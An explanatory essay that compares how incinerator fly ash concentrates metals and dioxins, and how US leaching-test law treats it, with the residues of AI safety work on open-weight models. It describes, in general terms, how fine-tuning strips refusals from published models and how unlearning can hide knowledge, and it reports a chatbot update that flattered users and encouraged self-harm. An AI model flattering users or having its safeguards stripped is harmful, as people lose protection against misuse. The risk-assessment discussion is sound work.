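# Fly ash and the residues of AI development: does making a model safe concentrate the danger somewhere else?

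## Incineration residues and AI artefacts: the terms of the comparison

Waste incineration plants burn refuse and usually turn the heat into electricity or hot water. Burning destroys most of the organic matter but not the metals, and leaves a much smaller quantity of ash, which saves landfill space. Much of the cadmium in household waste, and some of the lead and zinc, leaves the furnace with the exhaust gas. The boiler and filters collect these metals as part of a fine powder called fly ash, which several countries regulate more strictly than the coarse ash from the furnace floor.

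Developers of artificial intelligence also try to remove hazards from what they make. They delete dangerous documents from a model's training data, train models to decline harmful requests, or try to erase particular knowledge afterwards. This can leave behind, for example, a collection of deleted documents, a detachable part of the model that holds the dangerous knowledge, or a copy that someone else has altered. Can a process that makes most of its output safer leave a smaller residue that is more dangerous and harder to control? Chemists can answer much of this question for an incinerator by weighing and analysing its residues, but the answer for AI depends on what counts as the residue and how anyone would measure its danger.

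### From the furnace to the stack

At a typical municipal plant, a crane drops the waste onto a moving grate, a sloping metal floor that carries the burning material through the furnace. Fans blow air through the grate from below and inject more above it, so that the gases rising from the waste also burn. Glass, stones, other mineral matter and scrap metal drop off the far end as bottom ash. European rules require the gases to stay at 850 °C or more for at least two seconds, long enough to break down most toxic organic compounds.

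The hot gas then enters the boiler, where it heats water in banks of tubes and makes steam for a turbine. Dust settles on the tubes, and the operator removes it as boiler ash. The plant then cleans the gas. An electrostatic precipitator charges the dust particles and pulls them out of the gas, while a bag filter strains them out through fabric. Many plants also inject lime or sodium bicarbonate to neutralise acid gases, and activated carbon to take up mercury and dioxins, a family of chlorinated compounds, some of them highly toxic. Others wash the gas with water, and treating that water leaves a sludge. The cleaned gas goes up the stack.

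The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2019) gives typical dry quantities for each residue in its *Best Available Techniques (BAT) Reference Document for Waste Incineration*. A tonne of waste leaves 150 to 350 kg of bottom ash, 20 to 40 kg of boiler ash, 15 to 60 kg of fly ash depending on the cleaning system, and 1 to 15 kg of sludge. UK totals fit these ranges. Resource Media's *UK Energy from Waste facilities processed 16.8 million tonnes in 2024* reports 3.2 million tonnes of bottom ash, about 19% of the waste burned, and 515,000 tonnes of gas-cleaning residues, about 3%. Most of the rest leaves as gas. Resource Media's *Burning question* puts the 2025 average at 1.05 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of waste. The carbon dioxide weighs more than the waste because burning adds oxygen from the air.

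The term "fly ash" has two senses. In the narrow sense, it is only the dust that the gas carries out of the furnace, before the plant adds any chemicals. *Incineration Fly Ash and Its Treatment to Possible Utilization* (2020), a review from Zhejiang University in China, also describes a wider sense, common in studies of municipal plants, which covers everything that the precipitators and filters catch. In this sense, fly ash amounts to roughly 3–10% of the waste burned. The wider sense applies from here on, except where a source separates the two materials. It includes the lime that the plant adds, which increases the mass of the residue and dilutes the metal in it.

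The legal classification of the two main ashes reflects their difference in hazard. According to an estimate for the EU published by the campaign group Zero Waste Europe (2022), 4.6 million of 5.1 million tonnes of gas-cleaning residues are classified as hazardous (91%), compared with 1.9 million of 23.7 million tonnes of bottom ash (8%).

Coal-fired power stations also produce fly ash, but it is a different material, largely glassy silica and alumina. Builders use much of it to replace some of the cement in concrete, under technical standards for that use. Fly ash from municipal waste often contains more toxic metal, along with large amounts of soluble salt. China put it on the national hazardous waste list in 2016 and now requires treatment before disposal. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the JRC reports that about a third of municipal fly ash was used as asphalt filler without treatment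 at the plant. Even so, figures for the reuse of coal ash are a poor guide to what can safely be done with incinerator ash.

### Measuring concentration

Two ratios describe where a hazard goes. The transfer coefficient, T, is the share of a substance in the input that ends up in a given output. The enrichment factor, E, is the concentration of the substance in that output divided by its concentration in the input. Let M be the mass of the input and C the concentration of the substance in it, and let m and c be the same quantities for the residue. Then:

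T = (m × c) ÷ (M × C)

E = c ÷ C = T ÷ (m ÷ M)

In other words, dividing the residue's share of the substance by its share of the mass gives the enrichment.

In a hypothetical example, a plant burns 1,000 kg of waste containing 10 g of a toxic metal, and none of the metal escapes up the stack.

| Material | Mass | Metal | Concentration | T | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste | 1,000 kg | 10 g | 10 mg/kg | – | 1 |
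| Bottom ash | 190 kg | 1 g | 5.3 mg/kg | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Fly ash | 30 kg | 9 g | 300 mg/kg | 0.90 | 30 |

The fly ash has 3% of the mass and 90% of the metal, so its metal concentration is 30 times that of the original waste (0.90 ÷ 0.03). The bottom ash is more than six times as heavy as the fly ash and has about half the original waste's concentration. The total amount of metal is still 10 g. Real plants can come close to these proportions. In a test at a hazardous-waste incinerator that the JRC describes, fly ash made up 3% of the mass and held 94% of the cadmium.

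The factor of 30 combines two effects. First, burning removes the paper, plastic and water around the metal. If the 10 g were spread evenly through all 220 kg of ash, this alone would raise the concentration to about 45 mg/kg, or 4.5 times that of the waste. The remaining factor of 6.6 comes from sorting, since nearly all the metal goes into the finer ash. A process can therefore concentrate a hazard by removing the material around it, even without sorting.

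T can never exceed 1 for a metal, but it can for dioxins, at least in principle, because a plant destroys dioxins in the furnace and forms new ones as the gas cools. Neither ratio shows how much of a substance rainwater would wash out of the ash, which a leaching test estimates.

### What a model is and what developers do to it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists mainly of weights, which are billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces from the text it receives. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment with the real one, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of fragments. Engineers don't write facts about chemistry into the weights, and they can't simply look up where those facts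 are and delete them. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model and change it.

In data filtering, developers use software to flag hazardous documents, such as those on engineering viruses, and leave them out before training begins. Unlearning is further training, done afterwards, that aims to make a model lose what it has learned about a chosen subject while keeping its performance on other subjects steady. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give a reason to prefer filtering: models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and largest stage of training, and that knowledge has proved hard to remove in experiments.

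Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, and it usually needs far less computing than the original training. A company can fine-tune a model to decline harmful requests, and someone else who has the weights can fine-tune it to comply again.

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". In a simple version, a developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions and trains the student to reproduce them. The student has its own weights, often fewer than the teacher has. The developer needs the teacher's answers but not its weights. Any model made by changing or distilling another is a derivative of it.

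Open release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot close a model that it has already published, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written on behalf of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI products. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which runs on the company's own servers, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The company cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month.

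### Capability and safeguard

A model's capability is what someone can make it do, given enough time and skill. A safeguard limits what it does in use. Some safeguards are in the weights, such as the refusals that fine-tuning produces. Others are outside the model, such as filters that block certain questions or answers, and monitoring that detects abusive accounts.

Two models might both decline every request for help with a dangerous virus, even though one developer trained its model on virology and then trained it to refuse, while the other filtered virology out of the training data from the start. A tester who only asks questions will get the same result from both. If somebody fine-tunes the refusals away, the model trained on virology can give useful answers, but the filtered model can offer little unless the user supplies the missing documents with the question.

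Safeguards are easy to remove once a model's weights are public. A person running the model on their own machine can leave out the external filters. The protections inside the weights last longer, but perhaps not by much. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid techniques meant to make open-weight models resistant to misuse. Tse and colleagues use the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger.

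Unlearning does not fit neatly into this division. It aims to reduce capability, but Tse and colleagues also cite work in which it hid the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. In that case it worked as a safeguard, regardless of what the developer intended.

### Three separate claims

The comparison with fly ash contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

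The concentration claim is that the residue contains the hazard at a higher density than the input did. For ash, the enrichment factor shows whether this is true. Nobody can weigh a capability, so each AI case needs a substitute measure, such as the proportion of hazardous documents among those a filter removed, or an altered copy's score on a test of dangerous knowledge. The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Removing the refusals from a published model produces a copy more dangerous than the published version, but the copy has to be compared with the model before its safety training, because that was the input to the process. If the copy can do no more than that earlier model could, the hazard has returned without becoming more concentrated.

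The control claim is that the residue is harder to control than the input was. This does not follow from concentration, which may even make control easier. Fly ash is awkward to handle because it is dusty and its salts dissolve easily, but it collects in one place, in known quantities, where an operator can bag it. Before incineration, the cadmium in the ash was spread through household waste from thousands of separate bins.

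With AI, control mostly means that a developer can see how people use a model, restrict that use and withdraw the model if necessary. Open release ends all of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but Tse and colleagues warn that a skilled team can remove them once and publish the result for everyone else. Published weights cannot be recalled, however, whether or not the developer did any safety work on them. The control claim therefore requires evidence that the work of making a model safer has itself left the remaining hazard in a less controllable form.

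The practical claim about testing is that a hazardous residue should be tested before release, much as a laboratory test can help decide which landfill may take a load of ash. The AI counterpart is a tampering test, in which testers modify a model, for instance by fine-tuning it on dangerous material, to find the most dangerous thing anyone could make it do. According to Tse and colleagues, ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on that danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of worst-case assessment for open-weight models, but adds that it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

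Testing also has to be weighed against other responses. The JRC notes that collecting some batteries separately can significantly reduce the mercury that enters an incinerator, and filtering a model's training data applies the same idea. A developer can also keep the weights private. A test is worth running only if a bad result would change what happens next, and with open weights the developer can act on that result only before release.

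## A municipal incinerator: how metals and dioxins collect in fly ash

In the worked example above, 90% of a metal went into the fly ash. At real plants the share ranges from about 2% to more than 90%, depending mainly on how easily the metal vaporises in the furnace. Dioxins need a separate explanation because some of them form inside the plant.

### How metals reach the fly ash

Mercury boils at 357 °C, cadmium at 767 °C, zinc at 907 °C, lead at 1,750 °C and chromium at 2,672 °C. The furnace is hotter than 850 °C, and the gas in it can exceed 1,200 °C. On boiling points alone, mercury and cadmium should evaporate, lead and chromium should stay in the bottom ash, and zinc could do either.

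Chlorine changes this order. Household waste contains plenty of it, for instance in PVC plastic and salty food. Most heavy metals form chlorides that boil at lower temperatures than the metals themselves (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancements in Detoxification of Municipal Solid Waste Incineration Fly Ash*). The effect matters most for lead. A little chlorine lowers the temperature at which lead evaporates by several hundred degrees, so some of the lead leaves with the gas (Sørum, Fossum and colleagues, 1997, *Heavy Metal Partitioning in a Municipal Solid Waste Incinerator*).

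Fly ash also contains small solid grains that never evaporated. The air blowing up through the grate carries them along. They are mostly minerals rich in calcium, silicon and aluminium, and contain comparatively little toxic metal.

The gas cools in the boiler, and the vapours become solid again. Some form new particles less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, and some settle on particles already in the gas. Small particles have more surface for their weight, so a gram of them picks up more metal than a gram of coarse dust.

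Bergman, Rissler and colleagues (2026), in *Physicochemical Properties of Fine and Coarse Fly Ash Aerosol Particles*, measured how metals were divided between fine and coarse dust at a Scandinavian plant. They took dust straight from the gas duct, because the finest particles clump together once a precipitator has caught them. A cyclone, which spins the gas so that heavier particles drop out, separated the coarse dust from the fine. Particles smaller than about one micrometre made up 16% of the dust by mass but held more than half of its cadmium, lead and zinc. Cadmium and lead were about 17 times as concentrated in the fine dust as in the coarse, and zinc about six times. The crystals in the fine dust were largely sodium and potassium chlorides, as would be expected if they had condensed from vapour.

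The metal content of the ash also rises as the gas cools. Boiler ash from near the furnace, at about 500 °C, contained 20 mg of cadmium per kilogram. Ash from further along, at about 200 °C, contained 69 mg/kg, and ash from the precipitator contained 328 mg/kg. Lead rose from 1,068 to 3,515 to 9,960 mg/kg. The samples come from two neighbouring furnaces, so they don't follow a single stream of gas, but both furnaces burn waste from the same bunker and the increases are large.

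### How much of each metal goes where

Sørum and colleagues traced six metals through an incinerator in Trondheim, Norway, in 1995 and 1996. The plant had a moving grate, an electrostatic precipitator and a wet scrubber. Bottom ash came to 16.5% of the mass of the waste and precipitator dust to 0.37%. Solids from the scrubber water, pressed into a "filter cake", came to 0.02%. The table gives their results for five of the metals, with the enrichment factor (E) for each ash.

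| Metal | In the waste (mg/kg) | Share in bottom ash | Share in fly ash | E, bottom ash | E, fly ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmium | 5 | 63% | 24% | 3.8 | 65 |
| Zinc | 1,044 | 86% | 13% | 5.2 | 36 |
| Lead | 439 | 94% | 5% | 5.7 | 13 |
| Chromium | 21.1 | 98% | 2% | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Mercury | 1.6 | 6% | 2% | 0.4 | 5 |

Only about 17% of the waste remained as solids, and this loss of mass alone would raise a metal's concentration by a factor of 5.9. Chromium rose by almost exactly that factor in both ashes, so evaporation did not separate it between them, which makes it a useful baseline. Cadmium's increase in the fly ash was 11 times above that baseline.

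Fly ash had 65 times the cadmium concentration of the waste but held only a quarter of the cadmium. The plant produced roughly 14,300 tonnes of bottom ash a year against 320 tonnes of fly ash, so the bottom ash held more cadmium in total despite its much lower concentration. The fly ash amounted to 3.7 kg per tonne of waste, which is very little even for a grate furnace. With less mineral dust to dilute the cadmium, its concentration in the fly ash was correspondingly higher.

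One weakness of these percentages is that Sørum and colleagues calculated the metal entering the plant by adding up the metal in everything that left it, instead of analysing the waste. The shares therefore add up to 100% by construction, and an error in one output shifts all the others. The researchers also sampled the outputs at different times and took only three samples of fly ash.

Working backwards from the ash makes sense because household waste is too mixed to sample well, while ash is fairly uniform. In *The MSW Incinerator Plant*, a study of an incinerator at Wels in Austria, Morf (1998) proposes using incinerators to monitor what people throw away. Morf estimates that 20 samples of precipitator ash a year would give the waste's average cadmium and zinc content to within 10%, and its copper and lead content to within 20%. This works only if a reasonably steady share of each metal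 ends up in the plant's ash.

### Does fly ash hold most of the metal?

At many incinerators, most of the cadmium ends up in the fly ash, though not at Trondheim. Sørum and colleagues compare their results with a 1986 Swiss study by Brunner and Mönch, in which 12% of the cadmium stayed in the bottom ash. The precipitator caught 86% of the rest, so the fly ash held about 76% of all the cadmium. Bottom ash and gas accounted for 97.5% of the mass, leaving at most 2.5% for fly ash, so cadmium was at least 30 times as concentrated in the fly ash as in the original waste. At Burnaby in Canada, 3.7% of the cadmium stayed in the bottom ash, while at four Swedish plants the share ranged from 13% to 83%.

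Differences in furnace temperature and the amount of chlorine plausibly explain such a wide spread. Cadmium boils near the temperature of the burning waste, so even modest temperature differences between furnaces matter. Sørum and colleagues suspect that the Trondheim furnace ran relatively cool.

Lead is different, because the other studies cited found most of it, 58% to 89%, in the bottom ash. Zinc split almost evenly elsewhere, with 42% and 51% in the bottom ash in two studies. Copper mostly stays in the bottom ash, which held 92% of it at Wels. If fly ash made up 3% of the mass there, as in the worked example, the fly ash's copper concentration was less than three times that of the waste, and the bottom ash may well have been richer in copper.

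At Trondheim, 87% of the mercury ended up in the filter cake rather than in either ash, because it passed the precipitator as a gas and the scrubber then washed it out. Each year, some 21 tonnes of filter cake held about 120 kg of mercury, at around 3,600 times the concentration in the waste. The filter cake, which discussions of fly ash rarely mention, was therefore the plant's most concentrated residue. Where a plant injects activated carbon and collects it on a bag filter, much of the mercury joins the fly ash instead.

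The type of furnace also affects which metals collect in fly ash. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Fly Ash Composition from Municipal Solid Waste Incinerators*, analysed 240 samples from four plants in Hangzhou, China. Three plants had grate furnaces and one had a fluidised bed, in which air jets keep hot, sand-like material churning with the waste. Fly ash from the grate furnaces contained more lead and cadmium, while fly ash from the fluidised bed contained more copper, chromium and nickel. These last three metals evaporate less easily, but a strong current of gas can carry them out with the dust.

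Fly ash often holds less than half of a plant's lead, and nearly always less than half of its copper and chromium. Its hazard comes from concentration and from its soluble salts. *Cadmium as the Critical Limiting Factor* (2025) gives average metal concentrations in a set of Chinese fly ash samples and background levels in Chinese soil. Zinc was the most abundant toxic metal, at 3,720 mg/kg, or 50 times the soil level. Cadmium averaged only 138 mg/kg, but this was about 1,400 times the soil level. Chromium was less than three times its soil level.

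### How dioxins form again after the furnace

The dioxin family has 210 members, which differ in the number and position of their chlorine atoms. Seventeen are particularly toxic, though not equally so. Chemists express the toxicity of a mixture as a single figure, the toxic equivalent (TEQ). They multiply the quantity of each compound by its toxicity relative to the most toxic one and add up the results.

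Waste contains traces of dioxins when it arrives. Li and colleagues report that more than 99.95% of these break down in a furnace that keeps to the 850 °C rule. New dioxins form as the gas cools, mainly between 650 °C and 200 °C. In one route, chlorinated fragments of half-burnt material join together. In another, called de novo synthesis, unburnt carbon in the ash reacts with oxygen and chlorine, and copper and iron in the ash act as catalysts.

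Dioxins therefore both form and collect in the fly ash. Metals that evaporated in the furnace can take part in the reaction once they condense.

The amount of dioxin formed depends heavily on how long the gas stays in the critical temperature range. According to Li and colleagues, cooling the gas from 400 °C to 200 °C at more than 100 °C per second can cut dioxin formation by over 90%. Plants that make steam have a reason to cool the gas more slowly, because the boiler needs time to absorb the heat.

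### A dioxin balance for a Chinese plant

Zhang, Hai and Cheng (2012), in *Characterization and mass balance of dioxin*, measured what went into and came out of a large grate incinerator in southern China. It burned 345,600 tonnes of waste a year and produced 84,585 tonnes of bottom ash and 7,460 tonnes of fly ash, which included spent lime and activated carbon. Each of its two lines emitted 80,000 normal cubic metres (Nm³, measured at a standard temperature and pressure) of gas an hour for 8,640 hours a year.

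Dividing these quantities by the tonnes of waste gives the second column of the table. Multiplying by the measured concentrations gives the dioxin in each output.

| Output | Quantity per tonne of waste | Dioxin concentration (TEQ) | Dioxin per tonne of waste (TEQ) | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom ash | 245 kg | 12.94 ng/kg | 3.2 µg | 14.4% |
| Fly ash | 21.6 kg | 858 ng/kg | 18.5 µg | 84.2% |
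| Stack gas | 4,000 Nm³ | 0.078 ng/Nm³ | 0.3 µg | 1.4% |
| Total | | | 22.0 µg | 100% |

At this plant, then, fly ash holds most of the dioxin hazard. The same was true at an Italian plant that Zhang and colleagues cite, where filter and boiler ash together accounted for about 75% of the dioxin released and bottom ash for 22%.

The waste contained 15.6 µg TEQ of dioxins per tonne. The fly ash from each tonne contained 18.5 µg, a transfer coefficient of 1.19. No metal could reach that value, because incineration does not create metals. The enrichment factor was 55. The plant's three outputs together contained 41% more dioxin toxicity than the waste.

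That last figure is uncertain because the input, estimated from three 50 kg samples of waste, has a margin of plus or minus 7.4 µg, larger than the apparent gain of 6.4 µg. On these totals alone, the plant might have destroyed slightly more dioxin than it formed.

In the waste, the form with eight chlorine atoms made up 79% of the weight of the 17 toxic compounds, but it is only one-thousandth as toxic as the worst dioxin. About 97% of it disappeared. A far more toxic compound, 2,3,4,7,8-pentachlorodibenzofuran, rose from 3.6 µg per tonne in the waste to about 23 µg in the outputs, and it supplied over half of the fly ash's toxicity. This sixfold increase is better evidence than the overall balance that the plant made new dioxins.

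The same measurements give a very different result if one totals the dioxins by weight. The combined weight of the 17 compounds fell by 90%, from about 2,330 µg per tonne of waste to 235 µg in the outputs, although by toxicity the plant may have produced more than it received. TEQ is the better guide to harm, but the choice of measure matters even for something that chemists can weigh.

### Why a Spanish plant was both a source and a destroyer

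A Spanish study that Abad and colleagues published in 2000 got opposite results from two rounds of sampling. According to Zhang and colleagues, in one round 1.33 g TEQ of dioxins entered the plant a year and 4.64 g left, so the plant appeared to create a net 3.3 g a year. In the other, 9.62 g entered and 1.92 g left, so it appeared to destroy a net 7.7 g a year.

The sevenfold difference in the dioxin content of the waste was enough to determine whether more dioxin left the plant than entered it. If the two outputs were exchanged, the first round's output of 1.92 g would still exceed its input of 1.33 g, and the second round's output of 4.64 g would still be less than half its input of 9.62 g. The lower output in the second round suggests some improvement in how the plant ran, but the result would have reversed without it.

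This makes "net destroyer" a weak measure of a plant's performance. If the furnace breaks down nearly everything that arrives, its output depends mainly on how the gas burns and cools, and a plant can improve its balance just by receiving dirtier waste. Fabrellas, Rivera and colleagues (2001) used measurements from 1997 to 1999 to draw up a preliminary balance for Spain as a whole, which suggested that incinerators destroyed more dioxin than they released. Given the two results from Abad's plant, that finding reflects Spanish waste in those years as much as the incinerators.

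### What gas cleaning does to the ash

Zhang and colleagues also measured dioxins in the gas before cleaning, at 3.87 ng TEQ per Nm³. At 4,000 Nm³ of gas per tonne of waste, this comes to 15.5 µg per tonne. The lime scrubber, activated carbon and bag filter moved 15.2 µg of this into the fly ash and left 0.3 µg in the gas. Without this equipment, and with the bottom ash unchanged, the stack gas would have carried about 83% of the plant's dioxin output instead of 1.4%.

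Lime, carbon and filters capture dioxins without breaking them down. Some plants add a catalyst that destroys dioxins in the gas, so less dioxin ends up in their ash.

No such option exists for metals. The Trondheim plant released 8% of its cadmium, or 33 kg a year, through the stack. If the precipitator had caught that too, the fly ash would have contained about 31% more cadmium. The Burnaby plant, which used lime injection and a fabric filter, captured 99.8% of the cadmium in its gas. The difference between systems was larger for mercury. The precipitator in the Swiss study removed only 25% of it from the gas, while Trondheim's precipitator and scrubber together removed 95%.

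Cleaner air therefore means more toxic residues, which is usually a good trade-off. Fabrellas and colleagues report that annual dioxin emissions to air from Spanish incinerators fell from 20 g to 1.2 g TEQ after 1996. Nobody can recover dioxin or cadmium once it has left a chimney, so capturing it makes the hazard easier to control, as long as the ash stays where the operator puts it.

Like batteries, old electrical and electronic equipment is worth keeping out of the furnace, because it contributes a large part of the cadmium and mercury in household waste. Trondheim began collecting it separately in 1997, and it went to a special landfill for hazardous waste. Sørum and colleagues expected the plant's metal emissions to fall as a result of the separate collection.

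## City of Chicago v. Environmental Defense Fund: testing ash before landfill

US law classifies fly ash by a laboratory test of how much toxic metal washes out of it, and this classification determines where an operator may put the ash. For years many incinerators treated their ash as exempt from this rule because they burned mostly household waste. The Supreme Court rejected that view in May 1994, in *City of Chicago v. Environmental Defense Fund*. Nine months later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that a plant could mix its fly ash with its bottom ash before testing, which made the test easier to pass.

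### The household exemption

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 sorts waste into two classes. Subtitle C imposes strict rules on hazardous waste, from production to burial. Subtitle D regulates other waste much more loosely. Congress left EPA to decide which wastes were hazardous.

EPA's first rules, in 1980, exempted household waste, even though some of it, such as batteries and cleaning fluids, would otherwise have qualified as hazardous. The preamble extended the exemption to whatever remained after treatment, including ash. EPA did not address ash from plants that also burned waste from shops and factories.

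In 1984 Congress added section 3001(i), under which a plant that recovers energy from household waste and non-hazardous commercial waste does not count as "treating, storing, disposing of, or otherwise managing hazardous wastes". The section did not mention ash.

EPA changed its reading of the section, according to the chronology in its *Status of Municipal Waste Combustion (MWC) Ash* (1994). In 1985 it decided that the section exempted the plants but not their ash. In 1990 Congress barred EPA for two years from regulating the ash as hazardous. In September 1992 the agency's head, William Reilly, announced that the section also exempted the ash.

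The federal appeals courts also disagreed. The Second Circuit held that the ash was exempt, and the Seventh Circuit held that it was not. The Seventh Circuit declined to defer to EPA's 1992 memorandum because, according to *Sackcloth and Ash* (DeLong, 1994), the judges thought EPA had changed its mind too often.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

The Seventh Circuit case concerned an incinerator that Chicago had owned since 1971. It burned about 350,000 tons of waste a year, and the city sent the 110,000 to 140,000 tons of ash to landfills that were not licensed for hazardous waste. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued in 1988, alleging that the ash was toxic enough to count as hazardous. Chicago argued that, under section 3001(i), the hazardous-waste rules did not apply to its ash, and it did not claim to have followed them.

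The Supreme Court ruled against the city by seven votes to two. The act treats "generating" (producing) hazardous waste as a separate activity from treating, storing or disposing of it. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion, available on FindLaw with the dissent, relied on the fact that Congress had left generating out of the list in section 3001(i). Congress did include the word two years later in an exemption for equipment that collects methane from landfills. Scalia concluded that an incinerator could take in and burn household waste without the permits required for a hazardous-waste treatment site, but had the duties of a hazardous-waste producer if its ash was toxic enough. The same applied to a plant that recovered energy and burned only household waste.

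Waste legally classed as harmless can leave an incinerator as hazardous waste. Scalia explained that the contaminants in ash are "more concentrated and more readily leachable" than in the original waste. The enrichment factors at Trondheim support the claim about concentration. Leachability depends on the chemistry of the ash, which is why the law relies on a leaching test.

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissented. Stevens pointed out that Congress had titled the section a "clarification" of the household exemption, which had covered ash since 1980, and that the Senate committee's report on the bill had listed generation among the exempt activities. He also argued from the wording that if a plant is not deemed to be disposing of hazardous waste when it gets rid of its ash, that ash must be legally non-hazardous. DeLong thinks the dissent better describes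 what Congress was trying to do, although the majority is more accurate about what it actually did.

After the ruling, municipal incinerator ash is hazardous only if it shows a hazardous characteristic, because EPA has never put it on its lists of hazardous wastes. In practice, the characteristic is almost always that it leaches too much lead or cadmium. The law allows operators to judge whether their ash is hazardous from knowledge of the process, but ash varies so much that nearly all of them test it.

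### How the leaching test works

The test is the Toxicity Characteristic Leaching Procedure (TCLP), also called Method 1311. EPA adopted it for this purpose in 1990 to imitate what happens when waste lies among rotting rubbish in an ordinary landfill, where decay produces acids that seep through it. The steps for metals, most of which Moore, in *The Toxicity Characteristic Rule for Hazardous Waste Determination*, sets out, are as follows:

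1. The laboratory takes a representative sample and crushes any pieces too big for a 9.5 mm sieve. Fly ash is already fine enough.
2. It measures the sample's pH, a scale of acidity on which 7 is neutral and lower numbers are more acidic. An acidic waste gets a mild acetic acid solution of pH 4.93. An alkaline waste, such as fly ash containing lime, gets a stronger one of pH 2.88.
3. It adds 2 litres of the liquid to 100 grams of waste, or 20 parts of liquid to one of solid.
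4. A machine turns the bottle end over end for 18 hours.
5. The laboratory filters the liquid through glass fibre with pores of about 0.7 thousandths of a millimetre.
6. It measures each listed substance in the filtered liquid and compares the result with a legal limit. A waste that reaches any limit is hazardous.

The limits are 5 mg/L for lead and 1 mg/L for cadmium. Both were still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Toxicity characteristic*, the government's online text of the regulation.

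EPA derived these limits from drinking water standards, which then allowed 0.05 mg/L of lead and 0.01 mg/L of cadmium. It multiplied each by 100, on the assumption that soil and groundwater would dilute or trap most of the metal before it reached a well. According to EPA's *Hazardous Waste Management System; Identification and Listing of Hazardous Waste* (1990), the agency had first proposed a factor of 10. With few measurements to go on, it chose 100 so that any waste over the limit would be clearly hazardous.

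A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a failure. EPA warns that waste below the limits is not necessarily harmless. The limits have also not changed, although the drinking water standards they were based on have tightened. The US drinking water limit for arsenic is now 0.01 mg/L, so the leaching limit of 5 mg/L is 500 times as high.

At the test's 20-to-1 ratio of liquid to waste, if all of a metal dissolved, its concentration in the liquid in mg/L would be its content in the waste in mg/kg divided by 20. A waste with less than 100 mg/kg of lead or 20 mg/kg of cadmium therefore can't fail for those metals. Fly ash usually contains far more than that, so whether it passes depends on what fraction dissolves.

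Dioxins are not among the list's 40 entries. EPA lists some dioxin wastes as hazardous by name, as its *Final Rule Listing as Hazardous Wastes Certain Dioxin Containing Wastes* describes, but municipal ash isn't one of them. Adding dioxins to the test would achieve little, because they barely dissolve in water. An American plant could double the dioxin in its fly ash without changing the ash's federal classification.

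### Passing the test by mixing

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Heavy Metals Removing from Municipal Solid Waste Incineration Fly Ashes*, tested fly ash from a plant in Beijing. Each kilogram contained 1,144 mg of lead and 132 mg of cadmium. The researchers leached the ash using a Chinese method, with 10 litres of dilute sulphuric and nitric acid per kilogram. After about 18 hours, the liquid contained 12.82 mg/L of lead and 1.21 mg/L of cadmium. The Chinese limits for this test are also 5 mg/L for lead and 1 mg/L for cadmium, so the ash failed on both metals.

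Ten litres at 12.82 mg/L hold 128 mg of lead, so about 11% of the lead had dissolved, along with 9% of the cadmium. The American test uses 20 litres per kilogram, so the concentrations would halve if the same amounts dissolved. Lead would still fail, at 6.4 mg/L, but cadmium would pass, at 0.6 mg/L. In practice the liquids used in the two tests would dissolve different amounts, and the results aren't interchangeable even though the limits look identical.

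Suppose that an operator mixes the Beijing ash with bottom ash that contains no lead or cadmium, and that each ash leaches just as it would alone. The Chinese test would then give these results:

| Fly ash : clean ash | Lead in liquid (mg/L) | Cadmium in liquid (mg/L) | Total lead in mixture (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly ash alone | 12.82 | 1.21 | 1,144 |
| 1 : 1 | 6.41 | 0.61 | 572 |
| 1 : 3 | 3.21 | 0.30 | 286 |
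| 1 : 4 | 2.56 | 0.24 | 229 |

Any mixture with less than 39% fly ash would pass. Fly ash makes up 20–25% of all ash at American plants, so combining it with bottom ash in the proportions the plant produces would be enough. Mixing reverses the separation that took place in the furnace, but the mixture still contains all the lead that was in the fly ash.

In a 1989 study that DeLong cites, almost all samples of fly ash exceeded the limits for both lead and cadmium. All samples of bottom ash were below the cadmium limit, and most were below the lead limit, but some exceeded it. Most samples of combined ash passed for cadmium but failed for lead, so mixing the two didn't guarantee that the ash would pass.

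Leaching doesn't simply average out either, because it depends on acidity. Lead dissolves readily in strong acid and in strong alkali, but much less in between. Two litres of the more acidic TCLP liquid can neutralise only about 7 grams of slaked lime, and 100 grams of fly ash may contain more than that, so the liquid can end up alkaline. Adding bottom ash may move the liquid into or out of the range where little lead dissolves, so the true result could be well below or above the figure in the table.

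Much of the lead that stays in the ash during a test can still come out under other conditions. When Tian and colleagues washed the same ash at pH 2, with an electric current and a chemical that binds metals, they removed 98% of the lead and all the cadmium. Arsenic, however, came out effectively only at high pH.

### Where EPA's authority begins

American hazardous-waste rules normally prevent an operator from diluting a waste to pass the test. The operator must assess the waste where it is first produced, and a waste that fails there stays hazardous even if it is later mixed with something cleaner. If fly ash and bottom ash were separate wastes, plants would have to test each before combining them. But the Supreme Court had not said where in the plant the ash became subject to the law.

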